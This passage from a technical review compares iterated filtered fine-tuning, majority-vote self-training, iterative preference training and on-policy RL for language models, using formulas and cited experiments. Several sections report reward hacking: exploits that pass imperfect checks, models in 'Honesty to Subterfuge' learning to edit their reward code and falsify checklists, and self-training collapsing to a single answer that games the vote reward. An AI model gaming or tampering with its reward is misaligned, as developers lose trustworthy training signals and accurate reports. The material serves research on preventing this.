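A policy-gradient method updates the model directly towards higher expected reward. Unlike exact filtering, it can change the ratio between sound solutions and exploits even when both earn the same reward. Li and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, where every prompt has its own separate weights. The log-ratio of two accepted outputs to a prompt, with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, changes at the rate

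$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \frac{1}{N}(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V),$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts and $V$ is the probability that an output to this prompt passes. The more common output gains on the less common one. An exploit at 2% would therefore lose ground to a single sound answer at 18%. But if the 18% consisted of many different wordings at 1% each, the exploit would gain on every one of them.

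Li and colleagues tested the effect of sharing weights between prompts, as real models do, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. They trained a very small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and could compute the exact probability of every possible answer. The check accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. In some versions, the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in others it was the same for groups of problems or for all 64.

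At the start, about 13% of the accepted outputs to an average problem were wrong. After training, this fell to 2.5% when the check accepted a different wrong answer on each problem, and 97.4% of all outputs were correct. It rose to 16% when the check accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, and 84.0% of all outputs were correct. The check accepted the same number of wrong answers in both versions. When problems share weights, training on a problem where the check accepts a particular wrong answer makes that answer more likely on the others, and training on a problem where the check rejects it makes it less likely. The pattern disappeared when each problem had its own weights.

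The average of 16% depends heavily on one run out of ten that collapsed. The median was 11%, slightly below the starting level. But with three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 points. The result that widely accepted exploits do better than narrow ones is therefore more reliable than any prediction about whether an exploit will grow.

Moya and colleagues derive a more general condition for policy gradients. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the weights would have to move to make correct outputs, exploits and rejected outputs more probable, and let $q$ be the exploits' share of accepted outputs. In the limit of very small training steps, $q$ grows when

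$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct outputs over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct outputs. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$. A growing exploit can therefore speed up its own growth, which does not happen under exact filtering with a right-or-wrong check.

Researchers studying filtered fine-tuning have looked more at whether exploits generalise from one task to another. Denison and others (2024) designed five tasks that a model could game, ranging from flattery to editing the code that calculates its reward. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) used expert iteration to train GPT-4o-mini on slightly modified versions of the first four. At each stage, they kept successful outputs on one task and fine-tuned the latest checkpoint on them,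 rather than restarting from the base model.

When the model had one attempt at each task, none of three training runs produced a model that edited its reward. Two of the runs stopped early because the model produced too few successful outputs. In a second version, the model saw its reward after a failure, reflected on what went wrong and tried again, for up to five attempts in total. Two of three runs of this version produced models that edited their reward in rare cases, even though they had not trained on the task where they did so. Both versions generated the same number of output tokens per task.

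Reflection helped mainly by leading the model to exploits it would otherwise almost never produce. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini never falsified a checklist in 10,000 single attempts at one task, but it did so in 2% of sequences with reflection. Extra attempts and hints help a loop find solutions to hard problems, and they may also help it find exploits.

These experiments do not show whether expert iteration or policy gradients are safer. McKee-Reid and colleagues did not use a policy-gradient method, and their tasks gave high reward only for cheating, so honest solutions could not score as well as exploits. The results also may not apply to a loop that resets to the base model before each round. Each stage trained only on data from the newest task, so a reset would have erased what the model had learned from earlier tasks.

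### Supervised training against a learned reward model

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, made a more direct comparison, using a learned reward model as the imperfect check. In their method, a model based on LLaMA-7B writes a batch of outputs, typically 16, and the reward model picks the best. The language model takes one supervised training step on the selection and then writes a new batch. It always continues from its current weights, and it samples so often that it is close to on-policy training. The loss is

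$$L = \mathrm{KL}\left[\tilde p\,\|\,p_\theta\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[p_0\,\|\,p_\theta\right],$$

where $\tilde p$ is the distribution of the selected outputs, $p_\theta$ is the current model and $p_0$ is the original one. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the selected outputs. The second becomes large when the current model gives very low probability to text that the original would have written, so it discourages the model from using one response for everything.

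Without the penalty ($\beta = 0$), the model earned the highest rewards, but its answers became very similar. Mukobi and colleagues saw stock apologies, irrelevant platitudes and invented messages about working in technical support. With $\beta = 0.35$, rewards were slightly lower and the answers stayed about as varied as the original model's. The similarity score measures only repetition, so it would not detect an exploit that the model worded differently each time.

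The SuperHF paper also trained models on the same reward with PPO, a policy-gradient method. Starting from an instruction-tuned model, SuperHF earned more reward than PPO on new prompts. A second reward model calculated these scores, but it tended to agree with the one used in training, so it may have missed the same errors. GPT-4, a more independent judge, ranked the instruction-tuned SuperHF model highest of eight and gave low ratings to both PPO models and to a SuperHF model trained from plain LLaMA. Supervised training therefore did not prevent over-optimisation by itself, and the starting model also mattered.

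Resetting helped in a related experiment with PPO. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a policy with 410 million parameters over four rounds. In each round, they used a much larger reward model in place of human judges to compare pairs of the policy's latest outputs. They trained a new small reward model on these comparisons, then trained the policy to score well on it.

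Restarting the policy from its original fine-tuned weights each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover once they had learned to exploit the reward model. Their average score from the large model stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, while policies that restarted, using the same method of combining comparison data, improved every round. Policies that started partway between the original and new weights improved steadily on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

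Resetting worked well here because the check also improved. When a policy found an exploit, the large model could mark it as the worse output, and the next reward model learned from that judgement. In a loop with a fixed filter, outputs that used the same exploit would become training data.

### Cleaning the data and retraining

Resetting to the base model discards the weight changes that an exploit caused, but retraining brings them back unless developers remove the exploit from the data. The table continues the example of a 2% exploit, in which each round moves the model halfway to its targets. From round three onwards, developers remove every exploit from the data.

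| Exploits among all outputs (invented example) | Base model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, cleaned | Round 4, cleaned | Round 5, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting | 2% | 6% | 6% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Continuing | 2% | 6% | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

Once the data is cleaned, the reset loop recovers in one round, while the continuing loop unlearns the exploit gradually. But the exploit returns in a reset loop after a single cleaning, because the base model has it too. If developers clean only round three's data and leave the check unchanged, exploits fall from 10% of accepted outputs to 1.7%, then rise to 3.1% and 4.2% over the next two rounds and eventually return to 10%. To prevent this, developers have to either clean the data every round or fix the check.

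Finding exploits requires information from outside the training loop. Moya and colleagues prove that no one can tell from a complete record of training with a fixed check whether any accepted outputs are wrong, because the prompts, outputs and verdicts would be the same if every accepted output were correct. The argument also applies to filtered fine-tuning, so someone has to audit a sample of accepted outputs by another method. If 10% of accepted outputs are exploits, a random sample of 50 will almost certainly include one, but if only 1% are, a random sample of 100 will include none 37% of the time.

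Even a little contamination can matter, particularly if reinforcement learning follows. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that models could learn reward hacking from fine-tuning data in which only 1% of the examples contained it, and that the behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. In the invented example, a cleaning step that caught nine out of ten exploits would leave them in about 1% of the data.

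The number of gaps developers close in a check poorly predicts the benefit. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors and found that true accuracy after training differed by up to 38 percentage points. They recommend starting with wrong answers that the model already gives to many prompts. Before training, the developers of MiMo-V2.6 use a separate agent to search each programming environment for leaked solutions and other weaknesses.

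## Self-training that continues from the last checkpoint

If a program checks the answers, a missing test case lets through the same wrong answers in every round. When a model judges its own outputs, its judging errors change with its weights, so in a loop that continues from the last checkpoint, each update changes both the model that starts the next round and the labels it will train on.

The simplest form of self-judgement is a majority vote. The model answers a problem several times, and its most common answer becomes a pseudo-label, used in place of a recorded answer. A model can also score its own outputs against written criteria, as Self-Rewarding Language Models does, according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). Another option is to build preference pairs in which the preferred response is one of the model's own outputs. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*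 (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) chooses the pairs by voting, so that the model learns to prefer its most consistent answers. Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments always preferred the newest model's answers, so they needed no vote.

### One step of majority-vote training

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) studies Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), a majority-vote method. SRT is on-policy reinforcement learning, so both the weights and the labels change at every step.

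Each step begins with 16 mathematics problems. The current model, at first Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writes 32 solutions to each problem, and a program finds the most common final answer. Solutions with that answer earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. RLOO, a policy-gradient method, then updates the weights once, comparing each solution's reward with the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem. If the final answer is 7 in 20 solutions and 9 in the other 12, the update makes 7 more likely, even if it is wrong. The updated model then writes solutions to the next batch of problems, and its most common answers again determine the rewards.

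Voting requires no extra sampling, because reinforcement learning with recorded answers also uses many solutions per problem. The supervised counterpart, which Huang and others used in 2022, fine-tunes the model on the solutions that agree with the vote. Shafayat and colleagues report that earlier methods of this kind usually stopped after one or a few rounds.

### How a wrong answer gains votes

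Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem with probability 0.4 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6. Five samples decide the label, so the wrong answer wins if it appears at least three times. The probability of this is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68.$$

If the wrong answer wins the vote and training moves the model halfway to that label, the model's probability of giving that answer rises to 0.8. The answer then wins the next vote 94% of the time. A second win raises its probability to 0.9 and its chance of winning again to 99%.

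If the right answer wins the first vote instead, the wrong answer's probability falls to 0.3 and its chance of winning the next vote falls to 16%. Across all runs, about 70% eventually end with the model giving only the wrong answer, so average accuracy on this problem falls from 40% to 30%. If the right answer had started with a probability of 0.6, accuracy would have risen from 60% to 70%. Majority voting can therefore improve a model overall if its most common answers are usually right, even though it makes some errors permanent.

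He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive a similar effect for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy for the current labels gives that answer with probability

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

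This multiplies the answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer at 60% rises to about 80%, although a single training step produces only part of that increase. He et al. prove that if the same answer wins every vote and keeps gaining probability, the model eventually gives only that answer.

Under these assumptions, accuracy on the training problems would settle at the share of problems for which the model's most common answer was right at the start. The theorem does not explain why a model would later fail problems it used to get right, as happens when these loops collapse.

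### How long majority voting keeps working

Shafayat and colleagues trained separate models on three sets of competition mathematics problems and tested them on three others. Peak accuracy was roughly double the base model's. With two of the training sets, SRT matched the best accuracy from training on recorded answers.

The largest training set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems. Accuracy on it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training on recorded answers eventually reached. It then collapsed, while training on recorded answers kept improving the model slowly. The collapsed model wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem, which earned the maximum reward because all the samples agreed. A similar collapse occurred on the 12,000 training problems from MATH after more than two passes through the data.

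He et al. found the same rise and fall with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They tuned four training settings, including the number of samples and the strength of the KL penalty, and nearly every combination eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Majority voting still lasted longer than most of the other self-generated rewards they tested. Rewarding the probability of the whole output led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy (less uncertainty about each token) led to repetition.

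Training seems to be less stable with more problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites a result from He and colleagues that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. This fits what Shafayat and colleagues found when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without the answers: accuracy soon levelled off but did not collapse.

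Ding's explanation is that all the problems share the same weights. A habit such as always answering 0 can gain from the votes on every problem, while knowledge about one problem gains mainly from that problem. In Ding's simplified model, problem $i$ has two possible answers with log-odds

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem, $v$ is shared by all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the sharing. With three votes per problem, the average push on the log-odds of an answer with probability $p$ is

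$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The push favours whichever answer is ahead and is strongest when that answer's probability is $p \approx 0.79$. A small shift towards one answer, shared across problems, grows while $p$ is below this value for most problems and fades once it is above.

Adding problems delays the point at which they settle, because each one receives a smaller share of the training, but it does not slow the growth of the shared shift. Collapse therefore occurs when the size of the training set exceeds roughly

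$$N_c = \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln(F^\star/F_0)},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random shift, $F_0$ is the push at the starting probability, and $F^\star$ is the maximum push. To take invented values, let $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$. A model that gives its preferred answers with probability 0.6 would collapse above about 660 problems, and one that starts at 0.7 would collapse above about 3,400.

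Ding also trained a small transformer without labels. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. But the theory's predictions for individual runs, made from the starting network, were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

### What an external check and a base reset each break

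With an external check, the model's confidence no longer affects what counts as correct. Resetting to the base model means that each round no longer starts from the previous round's weights, but the latest model still chooses the labels.

The table continues the example with five samples. It assumes that the wrong answer wins every vote, and that the external check is always right and finds at least one correct sample each round. In the first round, at least one of the five samples is correct 92% of the time.

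| Probability of the wrong answer (invented example) | Base model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing, majority vote | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Resetting, majority vote | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Continuing, external check | 60% | 30% | 15% | 8% |
| Resetting, external check | 60% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Resetting stops the error from growing but does not correct it. After the first round, the right answer has about a 6% chance of winning each vote in the reset loop, while its chance in the continuing loop falls to 1% and then 0.1%.

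Shafayat and colleagues tested another way to stop the model being trained from determining its own labels, without an external check. They had the fixed base model vote on every problem in advance, then trained on the stored answers. Training was much more stable than with SRT, and performance was comparable. Some stored answers are wrong, but because they are fixed, a model that drifts towards giving every problem the same answer can't turn that answer into the label.

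Other experiments also suggest that the labels are the problem. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares GRPO training with true labels, majority-vote labels, and majority-vote labels with the wrong ones removed. When all the majority-vote labels were kept, label accuracy declined steadily before the model's performance dropped sharply. Removing the wrong labels stabilised training, but this is not a practical remedy because identifying them requires the true answers.

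Several proposed remedies try to improve the vote. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-stage vote to avoid popular but wrong answers, and reports better accuracy than ordinary majority voting on eight benchmarks. The labels still come from the model, so this reduces the feedback but doesn't eliminate it. A small set of recorded answers can at least show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues found that 1% of DAPO was enough to choose a checkpoint close to the best one for every test set.

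A model can still get worse when an external check grades its outputs. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write programs, using a fixed grader and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. In one run, accuracy rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Lin attributes the fall to over-optimisation, which narrowed the range of the model's solutions and overwrote its general programming ability.

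Lin also ran chains of ten 20-step stages, in which each stage continued from the last, and these ended at 11.8% accuracy on average. Continuing from the best checkpoint of each stage instead, and adjusting the length of the next stage to match, keeps the warm start but discards the most damaged weights. This raised average accuracy to 22.2%, though over only three runs (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 28.0%).

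### Preference training over several rounds

Iterative preference training can use the same self-generated labels, but its best-known results in mathematics depend on recorded answers. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 2 70B Chat and about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K. Their method is offline, meaning each round trains on a fixed set of outputs.

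In each round, the current model writes 30 solutions per problem, and a program sorts them by whether the final answer is right. Pang and colleagues add the human solution to the correct group so that this group is never empty. They then form ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution $y_w$ and a wrong one $y_l$. After filtering, this leaves 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The next model starts from the current weights $M_t$ and minimises

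$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{M_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{M_t(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{M_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{M_t(y_l\mid x)}\right) - \alpha\,\frac{\log M_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

The first part is the DPO loss, in which $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to the pair. The second part is the SFT loss on the correct solution, divided by the solution's length and weighted by $\alpha$. The new model then writes the solutions for the next round and becomes the reference model.

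The SFT part matters because DPO rewards only the gap between the two solutions. If the log-probability of the correct solution falls by 2 and that of the wrong one falls by 10, the DPO loss improves, even though the correct solution has become about seven times less likely. Pang and colleagues found that correct solutions did become less likely when they used DPO alone. One round of DPO alone reached 61.8% accuracy on GSM8K, and adding the SFT part raised this to 73.1%. Fine-tuning only on the correct solutions, as in a first round of STaR, reached 65.2%.

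Accuracy rose from 55.6% for the starting model to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds. The last round added only half a point, even though Pang and colleagues had raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two rounds to get more incorrect solutions. They note that the fixed set of problems probably limits how much the model can learn.

Doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave 74.8%, three points less than two rounds did. Pang and colleagues conclude that updating the model helps more than adding data. But the second round changed both the starting weights and the model that wrote the solutions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the warm start contributed.

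The recorded answers let the model pass a limit on simple majority-vote training. The starting model reached 70.7% on GSM8K with a majority vote over 32 samples, and the final model reached 81.6% with a single answer. If the starting model's votes had supplied the labels, many of the problems it later learned to solve would probably have had wrong labels.

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied six rounds of standard DPO to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 8,000 mathematics problems and pairing right answers with wrong ones. Performance had almost levelled off after three rounds, so they raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and finally to 1.2, which brought further gains.

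| Model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Update rule | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 32.0% |
| Tu and colleagues' model | Iterative DPO | 48.2% |
| DPO-R1-Zero | Iterative DPO | 47.0% |
| SimpleRL-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 48.8% |
| PURE-VR | Reinforcement learning | 47.7% |

The differences between the trained models are too small to rank them. One more correct answer on AIME 2024, one of the five benchmarks, would raise a model's average by about 0.7 points, which is more than the gap between Tu and colleagues' model and SimpleRL-Zero. Tu and colleagues used much less computation, training for about a day on four A800 processors, compared with 1.5 days on 32 H100s for SimpleRL-Zero.

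The result also depends on the base model. In a separate test of one round of DPO, the best version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 7.3 points on average and the best version of Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.1. Tu and colleagues still doubt that DPO can keep improving a model over long training, because they think it explores too little. *AIPO* (2024) reports that iterative preference training on synthetic data improved results but also made the model exploit length more.

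### SeRL and the methods it outperformed

*SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines majority voting with problems that the model writes itself. It starts with 500 problems from MATH. At every step, the current model writes new problems based on examples, answers each one several times, and is rewarded for answers that match the majority. SeRL updates the model with Reinforce++, a policy-gradient method, so it is reinforcement learning even though the training is divided into three rounds.

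Fang and colleagues compared it with two other methods, both of which use preference training. In Self-Rewarding DPO, the model also writes its own problems, but it scores its answers against written criteria. Iterative RPO, Pang and colleagues' method, uses recorded answers to the full MATH training set. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a test set of 500 problems.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Qwen2.5 7B, rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
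|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.6% | 74.2% |
| SeRL | 48.6%, 50.4%, 52.6% | 74.2%, 74.8%, 75.8% |
| Self-Rewarding DPO | 42.4%, 38.3%, 32.7% | 72.6%, 73.8%, 71.6% |
| Iterative RPO | 44.0%, 42.9%, 42.5% | 71.4%, 74.0%, 72.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with recorded answers | 49.7% (one round) | 74.8% (one round) |

With 500 problems, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the small changes for Qwen are inconclusive. Llama's 15-point fall under Self-Rewarding DPO is much too large to be explained by the chance choice of test problems. Poor judging probably contributed. Fang and colleagues compared both kinds of self-generated reward with the true rewards and found that, for both models, majority votes were more accurate than the model's scores for its own answers, and that Llama's scores were especially unreliable.

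Iterative RPO also fell below the starting model, but it used recorded answers, so wrong final-answer labels do not explain its decline. Fang and colleagues suspect that the SFT part of its loss made the models overfit the preferred solutions. Pang and colleagues found the same part essential, but they used an older, much larger model and 30 solutions per problem, while Fang and colleagues used four. The decline was uneven, and Llama improved from 84.6% to 87.6% on ASDiv, a set of elementary word problems, over three rounds of Iterative RPO.

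SeRL depended on a difficulty filter, which removes problems where the model's answers agree too little or too much. Without it, Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 dropped sharply after about 100 steps and ended at 11.6%. Its reasoning was often still correct, but it finished every solution with the answer 0. Removing problems where the answers agree too little makes it harder for an arbitrary answer to win the majority vote. Removing problems where nearly all the answers agree should also help once the model has started answering 0 to everything, since its answers then agree on every problem.

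Even with the filter, majority-vote accuracy over 16 samples, which limits what a model can learn from its own votes, stopped improving as the rounds continued for both models. Fang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the training mainly teaches a model to reach in one attempt the answers it could already reach by voting.

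## How on-policy reinforcement learning differs

When the reward comes from checking outputs against recorded answers, on-policy reinforcement learning and iterated SFT both use prompts, the model's outputs and a judgment of whether each output is correct. Even their first updates can be the same. They then diverge because reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the latest version of the model, usually learns from wrong outputs too, weights the prompts differently and never restarts from the base model.

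Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports that GRPO was about 11 points more accurate than filtered fine-tuning. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao et al., 2025) reports a gap of only one or two points when the filtered method also used fresh samples.

### An identical first step

In the expected reward, only the outputs' probabilities depend on the weights, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This gives

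$$\nabla_\theta J_x(\theta) = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

which is the plain policy gradient that REINFORCE estimates from samples. Filtered SFT instead follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^t}(y\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

where the samples come from the fixed weights $\theta^t$. If fine-tuning starts at $\theta = \theta^t$, the two expressions are equal. The first step of filtered SFT on fresh samples is therefore a policy-gradient step, as long as every accepted output counts equally.

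A loop that continues from the previous round's weights always starts training from the model that generated the data, but a loop that resets to the base model does so only in round one. In later rounds, it trains the base model on text from a fine-tuned model, so even the first step of each round differs from a policy-gradient step.

The methods then diverge, as the earlier invented example shows. The model gives correct answer A with probability 0.15, correct answer B with probability 0.05 and a wrong answer with probability 0.80. Suppose that each answer has its own logit, a score that the softmax function converts into a probability. For an answer with probability $p_i$ and reward $r_i$, the policy gradient on the logit is $p_i(r_i - J)$, where $J = 0.20$ is the success rate. One step changes the logits of A, B and the wrong answer by 0.12, 0.04 and −0.16 times the step size. A's logit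 rises three times as much as B's, so the ratio of A's probability to B's grows, as the earlier formula for two accepted outputs predicts.

Filtered SFT pushes each logit by the target probability minus the current one, which gives 0.60, 0.20 and −0.80. This update has the same direction as the policy gradient's but is larger, so A initially gains on B here too. But the targets stay at 0.75 and 0.25 throughout the round, and fitting them exactly returns the ratio of A to B to 3 to 1. Further rounds of exact filtering would leave it there. The policy gradient has no fixed target, and as A becomes more common, the model samples and reinforces it more often.

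| Invented example, with very small steps | A | B | Wrong | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15% | 5% | 80% | 3 to 1 |
| Filtered SFT, exact fit | 75% | 25% | 0% | 3 to 1 |
| Policy gradient, at 90% success | 83% | 7% | 10% | 12 to 1 |
| Policy gradient, at 99% success | 96.5% | 2.5% | 1% | 39 to 1 |

In a real model, answers share weights and the samples are finite, so the ratio will not follow these numbers. The example shows only that drawing fresh samples is not enough to preserve a rare solution.

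### Stale samples

After the first update, a round's samples no longer come from the current model. The SFT loss ignores this, but when PPO and GRPO reuse a batch, they multiply each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. They also clip this ratio. With a typical limit of 20%, samples of a correct one-token answer that had probability 0.15 stop raising that probability once it reaches 0.18. Raising it further requires new samples, whereas filtered SFT would keep raising the probability of answer A towards 0.75.

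Xiong and colleagues measured the effect of adding this correction to a filtered loop that samples often. Their baseline, RAFT ("reward-ranked fine-tuning"), draws four solutions to each of 1,024 mathematics problems, trains the current model on the correct ones and samples again. RAFT++ adds the probability ratio and clipping. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RAFT averaged 49.9% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and RAFT++ averaged 52.5%. Adding the ratio without clipping gave worse results than RAFT, possibly because a few very large ratios destabilised training.

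In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that reusing each batch of samples for several updates could slightly improve accuracy in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, but made training less stable. Using only fresh samples takes more computation, although careful engineering reduces the amount. They sampled in large batches, accumulated the gradient in smaller pieces and skipped outputs that would barely affect it. This cut training time by 83% compared with a standard implementation of GRPO, without losing accuracy.

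### Learning from failures

A filter gives wrong outputs no weight. Most policy-gradient methods instead subtract a baseline from the reward, usually the average reward for the prompt. If two of ten outputs are right, the baseline is 0.2, so each right output gets a weight of 0.8 and each wrong one a weight of −0.2.

Subtracting a fixed baseline does not change the policy gradient on average, because the probabilities of all outputs sum to one and the average of $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ over the model's own outputs is therefore zero. It helps by reducing noise when there are few samples. If all four samples for a prompt are correct, fine-tuning on the filtered samples still makes them more likely and unsampled correct outputs less likely. GRPO gives each of the four an advantage (its reward relative to the group) of zero, so they do not change the model.

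This may be why training only on successes reduced variety in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy dropped quickly, its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper clipping limit kept entropy higher and improved RAFT++'s performance late in training. Some of GRPO's advantage therefore seems to come from continued exploration, which a filtered method can partly recover without training on wrong outputs.

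Training on failures can also do harm. Xiong and colleagues gave right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of −1. Without a baseline, training on a prompt with only wrong samples makes all of them less likely but doesn't indicate which other output to prefer. On Llama 3.2 3B, plain REINFORCE with these rewards averaged 23.4%, below RAFT++ at 27.5% and GRPO at 29.4%. Removing the prompts with only wrong samples improved REINFORCE's training reward more than any other single change. Removing those with only right samples helped little, as did dividing the rewards by their standard deviation. GRPO automatically excludes both kinds of prompt because all their samples have zero advantage.

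Penalising wrong outputs can also make a model write more. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, point out that the original GRPO loss divides each output's advantage by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is therefore penalised by 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.0025 if it has 400. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, wrong answers became much longer under GRPO. Wrong answers also became longer when a simpler method trained on both right and wrong outputs, but not when it trained on right outputs alone. Longer answers after reinforcement learning are therefore weak evidence of better reasoning.

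### How much each prompt counts

The methods also weight easy and hard prompts differently. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms each maximise the average of an increasing function $h(p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on a prompt. For the plain policy gradient, $h(p) = p$. For filtering that gives every prompt equal weight, $h(p) = \log p$, provided it finds a correct output for each prompt.

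GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ when rewards are 0 or 1. With many samples, its average update is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;\nabla_\theta\log p,$$

which is the gradient of $h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

The table compares the methods on two prompts, one that the model solves 10% of the time and one that it solves 90% of the time. One pair of weights applies to the gradient of the log success rate, and the other to the gradient of the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$.

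| Method | $h(p)$ | Weights on log success (10%, 90%) | Weights on log-odds (10%, 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | $p$ | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.09, 0.09 |
| Filtering, equal weight per prompt | $\log p$ | 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| GRPO with standard-deviation scaling | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 0.33, 3 | 0.3, 0.3 |

By both measures, filtering gives the hard prompt relatively more weight than the other methods do. GRPO gives more weight to the log success rate of easy prompts, but that rate has little room to rise when a model already succeeds 90% of the time. In log-odds, GRPO weights the two prompts equally and gives the most weight, 0.5, to a prompt with a 50% success rate. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) and *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) use an equivalent measure, in which RLOO has a weight of $p(1-p)$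 and GRPO has the square root of that. Both methods therefore give the least weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard for the current model.

Prompts no longer get equal weight when the filter finds no correct attempts for some of them. If the model makes $M$ attempts at each prompt and training averages over the correct ones, the expected weight on log success is $1-(1-p)^M$, the chance that at least one attempt is correct. With one attempt, this equals $p$, as in the plain policy gradient. With 32 attempts, the weight is 0.97 for prompts solved 10% of the time and 0.48 for those solved 2% of the time, the same as the chances given earlier.

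*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another way to see the connection:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the $k=1$ term. The other terms reward solving a problem at least once in several attempts, which matters most when success is rare. The paper proposes using more of these terms as the sampling budget grows. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this objective as dividing the policy gradient by $p$, which gives more weight to prompts with rare successes. An on-policy method can therefore use the same weighting as the exact M-step of ReST-EM.

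Without a cap on solutions per prompt like ReST-EM's, filtering weights prompts by $p$ instead, as the plain policy gradient does.

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain success rate. If a model can reach 100% on every prompt, all of them have the same optimum. The choice affects which problems improve first. It also affects the final result when training is short or when gains on one prompt come at the expense of another. No choice of weights helps if neither the model nor the developer can produce a correct answer to learn from.

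### Staying close to the starting point

A base-reset loop limits drift by discarding each round's weights and restarting from the base model. On-policy training keeps updating the same weights, so developers limit drift with a low learning rate, clipping, a cap on the number of steps, or a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model.

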